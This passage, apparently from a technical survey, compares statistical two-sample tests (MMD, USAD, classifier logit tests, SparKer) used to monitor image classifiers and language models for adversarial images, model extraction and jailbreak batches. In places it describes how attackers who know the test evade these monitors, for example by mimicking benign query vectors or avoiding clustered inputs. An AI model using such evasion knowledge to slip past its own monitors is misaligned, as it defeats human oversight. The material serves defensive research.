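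An adversarial image has to alter the classifier's features in order to alter the label, but a two-sample test on those features can still miss the attack because it compares whole distributions. Suppose an attacker gives every cat picture the features of a typical dog picture, and every dog picture those of a typical cat picture. If the batch contains equal numbers of each, the distribution of features is the same as before, even though the classifier now mislabels every picture. The attacks that Gao and colleagues tested instead produced features unlike those of any ordinary class.

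A monitor that uses a separate encoder is even less certain to detect an attack, because an attack on the language model need not change another network's features. Liu and colleagues tested this weakness with one extraction method, aimed at a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Their simulated attacker favored queries whose vectors were close to those of benign traffic. At a 5% attack fraction, power fell from 84% to 78% with one selection rule and to 70% with another, while at 10% and above the monitor still detected every attack window. The selection also reduced the accuracy of the copied model from 76% to about 67%. The attacker chose only among existing queries, and Liu and colleagues warn that one who paraphrased them or searched a larger pool could match the benign distribution more closely.

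The choice of statistic can add further blind spots. The test on averages by Kirchler and colleagues misses any attack that leaves the mean hidden state unchanged. A characteristic kernel on the features would fix this, but it could not recover information the network has already discarded. SAMMD could in principle detect an attack that leaves no trace in the features, because the factor $q$ in its kernel compares the images pixel by pixel. Detection would then depend entirely on $q$, which operates on 3,072 numbers per image, and kernel tests have the least power in such high dimensions.

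## The view that the statistic should target the traces attacks leave

A defender who knows how attacks tend to change a network's features can build that knowledge into the statistic. Zhou and colleagues do this in USAD, their detector for adversarial images. They keep the penultimate-layer features and the permutation test, and change only the statistic. They argue that the MMD mainly detects a shift in the features' average. An attack may barely shift the average and still change how widely the features spread, or how much they move when someone adds noise to the image.

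### What the MMD registers in small samples

With a characteristic kernel, the MMD is positive whenever the distributions differ, so in principle it can detect any difference, and the argument concerns small samples. When Zhou and colleagues compared batches of clean and adversarial images, feature variance clearly separated the two, but their MMD values overlapped heavily.

Song and Chen (2020) found the same weakness in simulations without attacks, reported in *Generalized kernel two-sample tests*. They drew two samples of 50 points from Gaussian distributions in 50 dimensions and ran the MMD test at a 5% false-alarm rate. When one distribution had a slightly higher mean, power was 0.912. When it also had 4% more variance, power fell to 0.886, although the distributions now differed in two ways. With equal means and 10% more variance, power was 0.071, barely above the false-alarm rate.

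The three averages in the squared MMD explain the result. Let $A$ be the average similarity within the tighter sample, $B$ the average within the wider one, and $C$ the average between them. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = (A-C) + (B-C).$$

Points in the wider sample are farther from one another than from points in the tighter sample, so $B-C$ is negative, while $A-C$ is positive. With independent coordinates (Song and Chen used correlated ones) and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 10, the exact values for 10% more variance are $A=0.6095$, $B=0.5804$ and $C=0.5948$. The differences $A-C$ and $B-C$ are +0.0148 and −0.0144, which add up to only 0.0004. The mean shift from the first simulation gives 0.0131, about 35 times as much. But $A$ and $B$ differ by 0.029, and a statistic that compares them directly avoids the cancellation.

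### Variance discrepancy

The variance discrepancy (VD) makes that comparison. Let $\phi(x)$ be the hidden state of input $x$ and $k$ a kernel on hidden states. The spread of the reference distribution is

$$V_P = \mathbb{E}\,[k(\phi(x),\phi(x))] - \mathbb{E}\,[k(\phi(x),\phi(x'))],$$

with $V_Q$ defined in the same way for the batch's distribution, and

$$\mathrm{VD}(P,Q) = (V_P - V_Q)^2 .$$

With the Gaussian kernel that Zhou and colleagues use, the first term is 1, so $V_P$ is 1 minus the average similarity of two different inputs. It is near 0 for a tight cluster and rises as the inputs scatter. Because the difference is squared, the test responds whether a batch is more concentrated or more dispersed than the reference set.

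VD does not compare batch values with reference values. In the earlier six-number example, the average similarity was 0.937 within the reference values and 0.980 within the batch of 0.9 and 1.0. The estimated spreads are therefore 0.063 and 0.020, and VD is about 0.0018. A batch of 0.2 and 0.3, in the middle of the reference values, would give the same VD.

*Two-sample test based on maximum variance discrepancy* (Makigusa, 2020) proposes an earlier statistic for differences that the MMD does not detect. This statistic compares the full covariance of the two samples in the kernel's space, direction by direction, whereas VD compares only the total variance, which is easier to estimate from few inputs. When Zhou and colleagues ran both on the same images, with 50 in each sample, VD had higher power against all four attacks. The gap was large for one attack (0.957 versus 0.522) and small for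 another (0.453 versus 0.432).

### Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy

The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) measures how each input's features respond to noise. An attack usually changes an image just enough to alter the classifier's decision, so the altered image tends to lie near the boundary between two classes. Zhou and colleagues expect its features to be less stable there than those of an ordinary image.

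To measure this, they make $K=200$ noisy copies of each image by adding independent Gaussian noise $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K$ to its pixels, with a standard deviation of one intensity level out of 255. They pass every copy through the classifier and compute the covariance matrix of the resulting features,

$$\Sigma_x = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\phi(x+\delta_k)-\bar\phi_x\big)\big(\phi(x+\delta_k)-\bar\phi_x\big)^\top,$$

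where $\bar\phi_x$ is the average over the copies. (They first reduce the features to fewer dimensions with principal components.) Large entries in $\Sigma_x$ mean that the features move a lot under noise. Each image now has a matrix in place of a vector, and PCD is the squared MMD between the two collections of matrices:

$$\mathrm{PCD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,[\rho(\Sigma_x,\Sigma_{x'})] + \mathbb{E}\,[\rho(\Sigma_y,\Sigma_{y'})] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[\rho(\Sigma_x,\Sigma_y)] .$$

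Here $\rho$ is a kernel that measures the similarity of two matrices. Zhou and colleagues therefore still use the MMD, but they apply it to the features' response to noise.

The noisy copies make PCD slow to compute. With 50 images in each sample, a VD test on small photographs took 0.016 seconds and USAD, which includes PCD, took 0.132 seconds. On larger photographs the times were 0.015 and 0.772 seconds. Halving the number of copies to 100 left PCD's power unchanged at about 0.50 in a test with 10 images, but with 50 copies it dropped to 0.348.

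Zhou and colleagues used an artificial two-dimensional classifier to check that VD and PCD measure different things. Widening the spread of the batch raised VD from 0.004 to 0.218 and left PCD at zero, while moving the batch towards the decision boundary raised PCD from zero to 1.64 and left VD unchanged. On real adversarial images, they report that VD had more power against attacks that changed the spread more. This result is nearly guaranteed, because their measure of the change in spread is the square root of VD. PCD tended to do better when the images lay closer to the boundary, which is more informative because PCD does not use that distance.

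### How USAD combines the two

USAD puts the two estimates into a vector $T=(\widehat{\mathrm{VD}},\widehat{\mathrm{PCD}})^\top$ and computes

$$U = T^\top \hat S^{-1} T ,$$

where $\hat S$ is a 2 by 2 matrix that describes how VD and PCD vary together when there is no attack. To estimate it, the defender repeatedly draws two non-overlapping groups of clean images, of sizes $n$ and $m$, computes VD and PCD between them each time, and takes the covariance of the results.

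If the two statistics are uncorrelated on clean data, $U$ is the sum of their squares, each divided by its own variance, so a statistic that fluctuates a lot by chance counts for less. If they are positively correlated, $U$ is smaller when they agree. For example, when both statistics equal twice their standard deviation on clean data, $U$ is 8 without correlation but 4.4 with a correlation of 0.8, because much of the second reading repeats the first.

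The matrix stays fixed while the permutation test shuffles the images. The proof that the false-alarm rate stays at or below $\alpha$ requires $\hat S$ to be independent of the images under test, so the defender needs clean data beyond the reference set. The defender doesn't need attack examples, and knowledge about attacks affects the test only through the choice of VD and PCD.

The weighting comes from *DUAL* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which applies it to several MMD statistics with different kernels. Its experiments on artificial data showed why a simple sum of the statistics can work poorly. Combining a strong kernel with a weaker one could improve the test more than combining it with a more powerful one, if the weaker kernel's statistic was less correlated with the strong kernel's. But including a kernel with very little power made the combined test worse, however different that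 kernel was.

The weighting in USAD brings a modest gain. USAD had a power of 0.797 against PGD, a standard attack, with a limit of 1 intensity level per pixel and batches of 50, compared with 0.752 for an equal-weight sum and 0.769 for VD alone. At 2 levels the figures were 0.779, 0.755 and 0.777, so USAD had practically no advantage over VD.

### Results with small batches

The main experiment uses a ResNet-18 classifier and the CIFAR-10 photographs. PGD may change each pixel by at most 4 of 255 levels. The false-alarm rate is limited to 5%, and every batch consists entirely of adversarial images. The power figures are averages over 1,000 repetitions. SAMMD is the feature-based MMD test of Gao and colleagues, and MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL each combine several kernels.

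| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.650 | 0.832 |
| MMDAgg | 0.342 | 0.476 | 0.632 | 0.912 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.524 | 0.892 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With batches of 10 images, VD detected every attack batch, while the best MMD test missed a quarter of them. This is a large advantage for a monitor that cannot wait for hundreds of inputs. PCD, however, did worse than both MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL at that batch size.

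The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the MMD tests. Zhou and colleagues limited the three combined tests to two kernels each, to match the two statistics in USAD, although such tests can use many more. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2023) reports simulations in which tests with multiple kernels had more power than single-kernel tests, and their power fell more slowly as the dimension grew. But adding kernels does not always increase power. In the *DUAL* experiments, some random sets of five kernels beat the full set of 20. The results may also contain a labelling error, because the table above has MMD-FUSE ahead of MMDAgg at 50 images by 1.000 to 0.912, while another table for the same setting has MMDAgg ahead by 1.000 to 0.908.

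VD was not always the stronger component. The next table gives results for other attacks and classifiers, with batches of 50. FGSM and Carlini–Wagner are two more standard attacks, ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and ViT-B-16 is an image classifier that uses the transformer design, as language models do.

| Classifier, data and attack | SAMMD | PCD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
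| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, PGD at 1/255 | 0.192 | 0.251 | 0.653 | 0.663 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner at 1/255 | 0.055 | 0.206 | 0.596 | 0.640 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, PGD at 2/255 | 0.169 | 0.755 | 0.335 | 0.813 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, FGSM at 4/255 | 0.402 | 0.931 | 0.516 | 0.966 |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet, FGSM at 8/255 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.643 | 1.000 |

On ImageNet, PCD was far better than VD against PGD and FGSM. On ViT-B-16, VD missed about a third of the FGSM batches, while SAMMD detected them all. USAD matched or beat the better of its components in every row, which is the best argument for including PCD despite its drawbacks. USAD also detected every batch of 50 when the attacks targeted a different network from the one that supplied the features, whereas SAMMD's power fell as low as 0.193.

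Some of these figures are too unstable to justify three decimal places. For PGD at 3/255 on ResNet-18, with batches of 50, PCD has a power of 0.924 in one of Zhou and colleagues' tables and 0.313 in another, and they do not explain the difference. All the batches discussed so far consist entirely of attacked images, and power falls as the share of ordinary images rises.

The experiments cover images and, in one case, video. In the video experiment, Zhou and colleagues attacked 65 clips from two classes of human action and compared 40 adversarial frames with 40 clean frames from the same class. They detected 81.5% of the attacks and had no false alarms. Frames from one clip depend strongly on one another, so the permutation test's guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

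None of the experiments use language models, and the reasons for expecting these traces do not necessarily apply to them, because those reasons concern small changes that push an input across a boundary between classes. A prompt written to get round safety training need not be a small variation on an ordinary prompt, and a query meant to copy a model may be an ordinary question. VD could run on a language model's hidden states without modification, but PCD requires adding Gaussian noise to the input. Since noise cannot be added to words, a defender would have to add it to the vectors that represent them.

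### Attackers who know the test

If a statistic targets particular traces, an attacker who knows the statistic also knows which quantity to keep normal. Zhou and colleagues repeated the main experiment with attackers who knew which statistic the defender used.

| Statistic | 10 images, ordinary attack | 10 images, informed attack | 20, informed | 30, informed | 50, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
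| VD | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.614 |
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.768 | 0.914 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

VD lost most of its power and regained only part of it, even with 50 images. PCD lost much less. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can suppress the change in spread fairly easily, but has more trouble making the features stable under noise while still fooling the classifier. USAD kept more of its power than either component and regained all of it with 30 images.

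That recovery depends on the attack. With batches of 50, USAD's power was only 0.448 and PCD's was 0.415 against an informed version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Both are well above the false-alarm rate of 0.05, but more than half of the attack batches went undetected. Neither experiment includes an MMD test under the same conditions, so the results don't show whether a targeted statistic is easier or harder to evade than a general one.

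### What a targeted test gives up

If an attack moved every feature vector by the same amount in the same direction, VD would stay at zero, because the distances within the batch would not change. PCD would also stay at zero unless the response to noise changed. Zhou and colleagues prove that USAD's power approaches 1 as both samples grow if at least one of the two quantities differs between $P$ and $Q$. They give no such guarantee for other differences, and they say that USAD does not target pure shifts of the average.

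The weighting can include the MMD as a third statistic, which would cover that case. Zhou and colleagues tried this on ResNet-18 with batches of 50, but power against PGD fell from 0.769 to 0.611 at 1/255, the weakest attack, and from 0.775 to 0.697 at 2/255. From 3/255 upwards, both versions detected everything.

An extra statistic can lower power because it also fluctuates on clean data, which raises the alarm threshold. For example, if the statistics are independent and standard normal under the null hypothesis and the test adds their squares, the 5% threshold rises from 5.99 for two statistics to 7.81 for three. If the third carries little information about the attack, the test detects the same signal from the other two less often. This agrees with what *DUAL* reports about weak kernels.

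Giving up some power can protect against attacks that move the average. Song and Chen designed a test that makes this trade-off. Their statistic is the sum of two squared terms. One is equivalent to the permutation test on the MMD, and the other is based on the difference between the average similarities within the two samples. With a Gaussian kernel and equal sample sizes, that difference gives the same permutation test as VD. On their Gaussian data, the combined test had about the same power as the MMD for shifts of the mean and much more for changes in variance. Whether a defender should make the same trade-off depends on how confident they are about the traces that future attacks will leave. The ablation by Zhou and colleagues measures only the lost power, because it includes no attack that mainly changes the average.

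Nor does the targeting rule out alarms from benign shifts, if they change the spread of the features or their stability under noise.

### Contributions of individual inputs

The ranking of inputs after an alarm relies on writing VD and PCD as sums over the batch. For VD, the share of input $y_j$ in the batch's estimated spread $\hat V_Y$ is

$$v_j = \frac{k(\phi(y_j),\phi(y_j))}{m} - \sum_{i\neq j}\frac{k(\phi(y_i),\phi(y_j))}{m(m-1)} .$$

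With a Gaussian kernel this is 1 minus the input's average similarity to the rest of the batch, divided by $m$. If $\hat V_X$ is the estimated spread of the reference set, the input's contribution to VD is

$$\big(\hat V_X-\hat V_Y\big)\Big(\frac{\hat V_X}{m}-v_j\Big),$$

and these contributions add up to $(\hat V_X-\hat V_Y)^2$, the estimate of VD. When the batch is more dispersed than the reference set, the inputs least like the others contribute most. When it is more concentrated, the inputs most like the others do.

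Suppose a batch has four images. Three have a similarity of 0.9 with one another, and the fourth has a similarity of 0.3 with each of them. The batch's spread is then 0.4. If the reference set's spread is 0.2, VD is 0.04, of which the odd image contributes 0.025 and the others 0.005 each. An investigator would start with the odd image, but the arithmetic would be the same if that image were ordinary and the other three were attacks.

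The contributions to PCD are less ambiguous because they include a comparison with the reference set. For input $y_j$ the contribution is

$$c_j = \frac{\bar\rho_X}{m} - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho(\Sigma_{x_i},\Sigma_{y_j}) + \sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\rho(\Sigma_{y_i},\Sigma_{y_j})}{m(m-1)},$$

where $\bar\rho_X$ is the average similarity between different reference inputs. It is large for an input whose response to noise differs from that of the reference inputs and resembles that of the rest of the batch. Zhou and colleagues suggest combining the two lists with the weights from $\hat S^{-1}$. The ranking carries no guarantee, and they report no experiment on how often the inputs at the top are attacks.

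## The view that the test should learn where the traffic differs

USAD looks for two specific traces, and a standard MMD test compares whole distributions using a similarity score fixed in advance. A defender who doesn't know what form the next attack will take can instead fit the test to the data, using a model to find the region where the batch and the reference set differ. The statistic then measures that difference. This should help most against rare attacks, which may fall in one small region of the feature space and leave the rest of the traffic unchanged.

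However, a model flexible enough to find every attack will also find the chance differences that exist between any two samples of ordinary prompts. A learned test must therefore either measure the difference on inputs that the model did not see in training, or repeat the whole search on clean batches to estimate how large a difference chance produces.

### Classifier two-sample tests

A classifier can learn to tell reference inputs from batch inputs without any attack examples, because the defender always knows which set an input came from. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can beat guessing on new inputs, so its performance on held-out inputs can serve as a test statistic. Earlier neural tests used its accuracy. Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, use the logit $f(x)$ instead, which is the logarithm of the estimated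 odds that $x$ belongs to the batch. Their test has four steps:

1. Split the pooled data into a training half and a test half.
2. Train the classifier on the training half.
3. On the test half, which has $n'$ reference inputs and $m'$ batch inputs, compute
$$\hat T=\frac{1}{m'}\sum_{j=1}^{m'} f(y_j)-\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i=1}^{n'} f(x_i).$$
4. Run a permutation test on the test half, with a few hundred shuffles.

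The shuffles take almost no compute, because each input keeps its logit and only the labels change. The logit also reflects how confident the classifier is. Two inputs that the classifier assigns to the batch with 51% and 99.9% confidence count equally towards accuracy, but their logits are 0.04 and 6.9.

With equal sample sizes, the ideal logit is $\log\big(q(x)/p(x)\big)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the reference distribution $P$ and the batch distribution $Q$. $\hat T$ then estimates the sum of the KL divergences between $P$ and $Q$ in both directions. The fitted logit also shows where the distributions differ, since it is high where the batch is denser than the reference set and low where the batch is sparser.

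Cheng and Cloninger report that the logit test did better than accuracy-based tests and compared favorably with certain MMD tests on artificial data and handwritten digits. They also prove that the test has power if the network is large enough. If the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, the size needed depends on the dimension of that surface, not on the number of coordinates. This would help when testing hidden states if ordinary prompts occupy only a small part of the several thousand dimensions available.

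Rare attacks are harder for such a test to detect. Suppose the defender compares 300 batch inputs with 300 reference inputs, and 15 of the batch inputs are attacks. The training and held-out halves then each contain seven or eight attacks. Even a perfect classifier, which recognises all the attacks and assigns everything else to the reference set, has an expected accuracy of only 52.5%. A permutation test could still detect this difference, since the p-value is about 0.007 if the classifier flags seven held-out inputs and all seven come from the batch. But the classifier would have to learn to recognise attacks from about eight examples, without knowing which ones they are. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate 300 training points perfectly, however they are labelled, so the classifier can fit its training half without learning anything about the attacks.

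Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, give this weakness as a reason to build a different kind of learned test. They do not measure the weakness directly, because none of the methods they compare against is a neural classifier scored on held-out data.

### The statistic behind SparKer

The SparKer test draws on methods from particle physics, where a new particle may show up as a few extra collisions among thousands of ordinary ones. It uses all the data both to fit the model and to compute the statistic, so it doesn't lose attack inputs by splitting the data.

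The model is again a function $f$ that estimates the logarithm of the batch's density divided by the reference set's. Training minimises the loss

$$L(f)=\frac{m}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(e^{f(x_i)}-1\big)-\sum_{j=1}^{m}f(y_j),$$

and the test statistic is $t=-2L(f)$ for the fitted function. High values of $f$ at batch inputs lower the loss, and high values at reference inputs raise it. The factor $m/n$ scales the reference set down to the size of the batch. If $f$ is zero everywhere, which means no difference, $t$ is zero as well. Up to the limits of the model, $t$ is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the batch is under the best-fitting alternative than under the null hypothesis.

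A simple case shows what the statistic rewards. Let $f$ take a constant value $c$ in one region and zero elsewhere. If the scaled reference set predicts $\nu$ inputs in the region and the batch has $k$, the loss is lowest at $c=\log(k/\nu)$, and

$$t=2\left[k\log\frac{k}{\nu}-(k-\nu)\right].$$

The statistic $t$ is 23.0 for a region with 12 inputs where the reference set predicts 2, but 0.2 for a region with 510 inputs where it predicts 500. Both regions have ten more inputs than predicted, but the excess in the second is well within the range of chance. A good test for rare attacks must therefore draw the region tightly around them.

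### Kernels that compete and narrow

SparKer builds $f$ from a small number $M$ of Gaussian kernels, five by default. Kernel $i$ has a centre $c_i$, a height $a_i$ and a width (bandwidth) $\sigma$ that it shares with the others. With $k_i(x)$ for the Gaussian similarity between $x$ and $c_i$,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}a_i\,\frac{k_i(x)^2}{\sum_{j}k_j(x)} .$$

A positive height marks a region where the batch has too many inputs, and a negative height marks one where it has too few. Far from every centre, $f$ is close to zero without any fitting, so the large regions where the two samples agree need no kernels. Even five kernels make a sizeable model, since in a space of 1,000 dimensions they have 5,000 centre coordinates and five heights to learn.

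Each kernel starts at a randomly chosen data point, with its height set to zero. During training, a kernel with a positive height moves towards nearby batch inputs and away from nearby reference inputs. Where the two kinds of input are balanced, these effects roughly cancel.

The division by $\sum_j k_j(x)$ makes the kernels compete. If two kernels have the values 0.8 and 0.2 at some input, they would contribute to $f$ in the ratio 4 to 1 without the division, but the division makes their weights 0.64 and 0.04, a ratio of 16 to 1. It also pushes away the weaker of two kernels that settle in one place with heights of the same sign. Grosso and colleagues illustrated this in one dimension with two kernels and two anomalous points, at −5 and −10. Both kernels ended at −10 without competition, while one ended at each point with it.

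SparKer shrinks the kernel width steadily throughout training. A narrow kernel far from an anomaly gets almost no gradient towards it, whereas a broad one responds to distant points but cannot separate the anomaly from its surroundings. By a rule of thumb from Grosso and colleagues, $N$ anomalies in a neighbourhood of $s$ points stand out by about $N/\sqrt{s}$ chance fluctuations. Ten anomalies therefore stand out by 0.2 fluctuations in a neighbourhood of 2,500 points, but by 2 in a neighbourhood of 25. The width starts at twice the 99th percentile of the distances between data points and ends at half the 1st percentile. In a test with one kernel and a single anomaly at −10, the kernel found the anomaly with a fixed width of 1, but with widths of 5, 0.5 and 0.05 it either failed or took too long. With a shrinking width, it found the anomaly and located it more precisely.

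The defender cannot know which width suits an attack, so SparKer saves the model at $r$ widths $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_r$, computes a p-value at each, and combines them:

$$T=\frac12\left[-\log\min_{s}p_{\sigma_s}+\frac1r\sum_{s=1}^{r}\big(-\log p_{\sigma_s}\big)\right].$$

The first term responds to an attack visible at one width, and the second to an attack moderately visible at many widths. To calibrate the test, Grosso and colleagues retrain the model on many clean batches and compare $T$ with the values from those batches.

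They tested two of these choices on an artificial problem, with about five anomalous points in the far tail of a sample of 2,000. Power at a 5% false-alarm rate was 0.86 with competition and 0.72 without it. When they trained the same kernels with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, instead of the SparKer loss, power was 0.68, and with squared error it was 0.61. Cross-entropy falls little further once the model is confident about an input, whereas the SparKer loss keeps pushing $f$ upwards. At an isolated batch input it would push $f$ up without limit, so the method caps the heights of the kernels.

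### How a more flexible model can lose power

A model with more kernels can fit more kinds of attack, but also more chance patterns in clean data, which raises the alarm threshold, just as adding a statistic does in USAD.

In a simple case, the model picks the most unusual of several separate regions. For one region chosen in advance, and with enough inputs for the usual approximation to hold, $t$ exceeds 3.84 in 5% of clean batches. If the model can choose among 1,000 regions, the largest $t$ exceeds 16.4 in 5% of clean batches. The same attack, with $t=10$, would raise an alarm in the first case but not in the second.

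Grosso and colleagues saw a large loss of this kind in simulated particle collisions, each described by five measurements. They added about ten events from a hypothetical heavy particle to a sample of roughly 8,000. The test's power was 0.70 with two kernels, 0.32 with five and 0.13 with 50. On the artificial tail problem, however, power was 0.62 with two kernels and 0.86 with either five or 50. Too few kernels may fail to reach the anomaly in the available training time. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't see which number works best before choosing, but can run the test with two and with five kernels and combine the p-values. The combined test had a power of 0.66 on the collisions and 0.85 on the tail problem, close to the better of the two in each case.

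### Experiments with image features and text embeddings

The experiments with images and text used five kernels. Grosso and colleagues used 300 clean batches to set the threshold at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and estimated power from 100 batches that contained anomalies. For each application, they used only clean data to choose the number of training steps and the cap on the heights.

The image experiment compares 1,000 photographs with a reference set of 10,000 from ImageNet. The features are a ResNet-50 classifier's 1,000 output scores for each image, one per ImageNet class. Grosso and colleagues replaced some of the photographs with pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class but which the classifier still labels with high confidence. With ten striped pictures in the batch (1%), SparKer had a power of 46%. Rival methods designed to detect unfamiliar images had a power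 below 20%.

The fitted function also identified the anomalous images, picking out 92.5% of the striped pictures and 1.1% of the ordinary ones at one threshold. If 1% of a batch of 1,000 images were anomalous, an investigator would get about nine striped pictures and 11 ordinary ones. Many of the ordinary photographs above the threshold also contained stripes, and the classifier labelled the centres of the two most relevant kernels "zebra". The test had thus detected a visual property that some ordinary images share, so a harmless increase in photographs of zebras might well cause an alarm.

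These rates may be inflated because the model scored the same images it was fitted to. In separate experiments on artificial data, Grosso and colleagues trained on one half of the data and scored the other, with a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary points. SparKer identified 93% to 94% of anomalies in the tails of a one-dimensional distribution, but only 22% of those in its dense centre. The test can therefore reliably detect that a batch contains anomalies while failing to identify most of them.

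The text experiment is closer to monitoring a language model, although it contains no attack. Grosso and colleagues asked the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct for random stanzas from Dante's *Divine Comedy*, and the lines it produced were often invented. They mixed these lines into samples of 1,000 lines, at shares from 2% to 20%, and used a separate sentence encoder to turn each line into 384 numbers. At a share of 5%, or 50 generated lines, SparKer had almost full power, which they put at no less than five times that of the rival methods they considered. This comparison needs qualifying, because elsewhere in the paper they name Falkon, a related test with many more kernels, as the only alternative that kept high sensitivity across the applications.

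Many of the highest-scoring lines began with "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), which never occurs in the poem. Many others began with "E come quei che" ("and like those who"), which does occur but which the language model used repeatedly with new endings. Grosso and colleagues had removed exact duplicates, but these near-copies still made the generated text easy to detect, because they formed dense clusters that a few local kernels can pick out. An attacker who sends thousands of variations on one template might leave similar clusters. The experiment provides little evidence about attackers who write every prompt from scratch, since their prompts may not cluster this way.

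Three further applications used different kinds of data:

| Data | Numbers per item | Reference set | Batch | Share of anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave signals | 4 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 1–5% |
| Sprays of particles from collisions | 128 | 100,000 | about 20,000 | 0.5–2% |
| Butterfly photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 5–20% |

Across these applications and the two above, SparKer did about as well as the other tests or better. On the particle sprays, Grosso and colleagues also varied the number of features, retraining the network that computes them each time, and the power of every test stayed roughly constant. This is consistent with the loss of power that Reddi and colleagues found, because a retrained network can keep the difference visible however many features it computes.

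In a final application, Grosso and colleagues looked for a difference spread across a whole dataset. They used SparKer to compare 10,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs with 100,000 images that a generative model had made to imitate them. The p-value was at most 0.005, so SparKer can also detect some differences that affect many inputs.

### Where other tests do as well or better

SparKer's limits show most clearly in simulations where Grosso and colleagues controlled the location and size of every anomaly. The table gives power at a 5% false-alarm rate for some of these simulations. "Combined" is SparKer run with two and with five kernels. Falkon here uses 1,000 kernels with fixed centres and computes the same kind of statistic as SparKer. The MMD test combines several bandwidths. The last column is for a test that averages each batch point's distance to its nearest reference points.

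| Anomaly | SparKer, 5 kernels | SparKer, combined | Falkon | MMD | Neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension: 90 points in the dense region | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| One dimension: 5 points in the far tail | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Two dimensions: 40 points in a dense region | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Two dimensions: 4 points in an empty gap | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
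| Two dimensions: one of four clusters wider | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| Two dimensions: one of four clusters narrower | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Collisions: about 10 events from a heavy particle | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Collisions: about 21 events without a common mass | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.85 |

A test other than SparKer has the highest power in six of the eight rows, though the gap in the third row is within the noise expected from 100 repetitions. SparKer's advantage is that its power isn't near zero in any row. The MMD test detects 90 extra points in the dense region every time but almost never detects five in the tail. The distance test is nearly as good as SparKer in the tail but useless in the dense region. A defender who knew where the attack would appear could choose a better test, but the argument for learning applies to defenders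 who don't know this.

On diffuse collision anomalies, SparKer with two kernels had a power of 0.71, compared with 0.85 for the neighbour-distance test and 0.92 for a simple score based on the estimated density of the reference set. Grosso and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their results when they write that SparKer with two kernels had the highest power of all methods on both kinds of collision anomaly.

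The rows with a wider or narrower cluster are the most relevant to adversarial images. In these rows the change affects a quarter of the distribution, which breaks the assumption of rare changes behind using only a few local kernels. Similarly, the attacks that Zhou and colleagues studied altered every image in a batch and often changed the spread of the features. Grosso and colleagues did not test SparKer on adversarial images, but these rows suggest that a test aimed at changes in spread might detect them better. They also did not consider an attacker who knew about the test. Such an attacker could try to avoid forming clusters, for example by spreading the attack inputs across regions that are already dense.

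### A learned test on a language model's hidden states

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) applies an adaptive test to the company's situation in the opening example. The test compares a language model's hidden states for incoming prompts with an attack-free reference set. Most of the incoming prompts are ordinary, but a small share are jailbreaks, attacks that try to get around the model's safety training. The reason to adapt the test is that new attacks can get past fixed rules. The test returns an anomaly score and learned features that show where the attack signal lies in the hidden-state space.

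The test reportedly detected attacks in the llama3-jailbreaks collection significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The abstract gives no power figures, batch sizes or attack fractions, so it is unclear how large the improvement was or how it would compare with SparKer's results. The abstract also doesn't name the statistic, and its description would fit SparKer as well as other learned tests.

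The second finding is that the learned features divide the jailbreaks into two groups, scaffolded prompts and direct ones. "Scaffolded" presumably means that the request is embedded in other material, such as a role-play or a set of instructions. The two groups correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* takes this as evidence against the idea that a single direction governs whether a model refuses a request. If all jailbreaks worked by moving the hidden state along one such direction, the two groups should share that movement.

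Near-perpendicular directions are unremarkable in themselves, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 1/64. The finding is informative because both groups are jailbreaks and might have been expected to overlap. However, the two groups could differ mainly in format while a smaller shared movement controls refusal. Format is a plausible explanation because the same division also appears in benign prompts.

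A monitor that compares batch averages loses some of the signal when attacks divide into groups that shift the hidden state in different directions. If all attack prompts shift it by the same distance in the same direction, an attack fraction of $\eta$ moves the batch average by $\eta$ times that distance. If half of them shift it in one direction and half in a perpendicular one, the average moves only 0.71 times as far. A test that can learn two separate features could detect each group on its own. But if those features describe how a prompt is put together, they may also respond when ordinary customers start using longer templates.

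## The view that inputs should be scored one at a time

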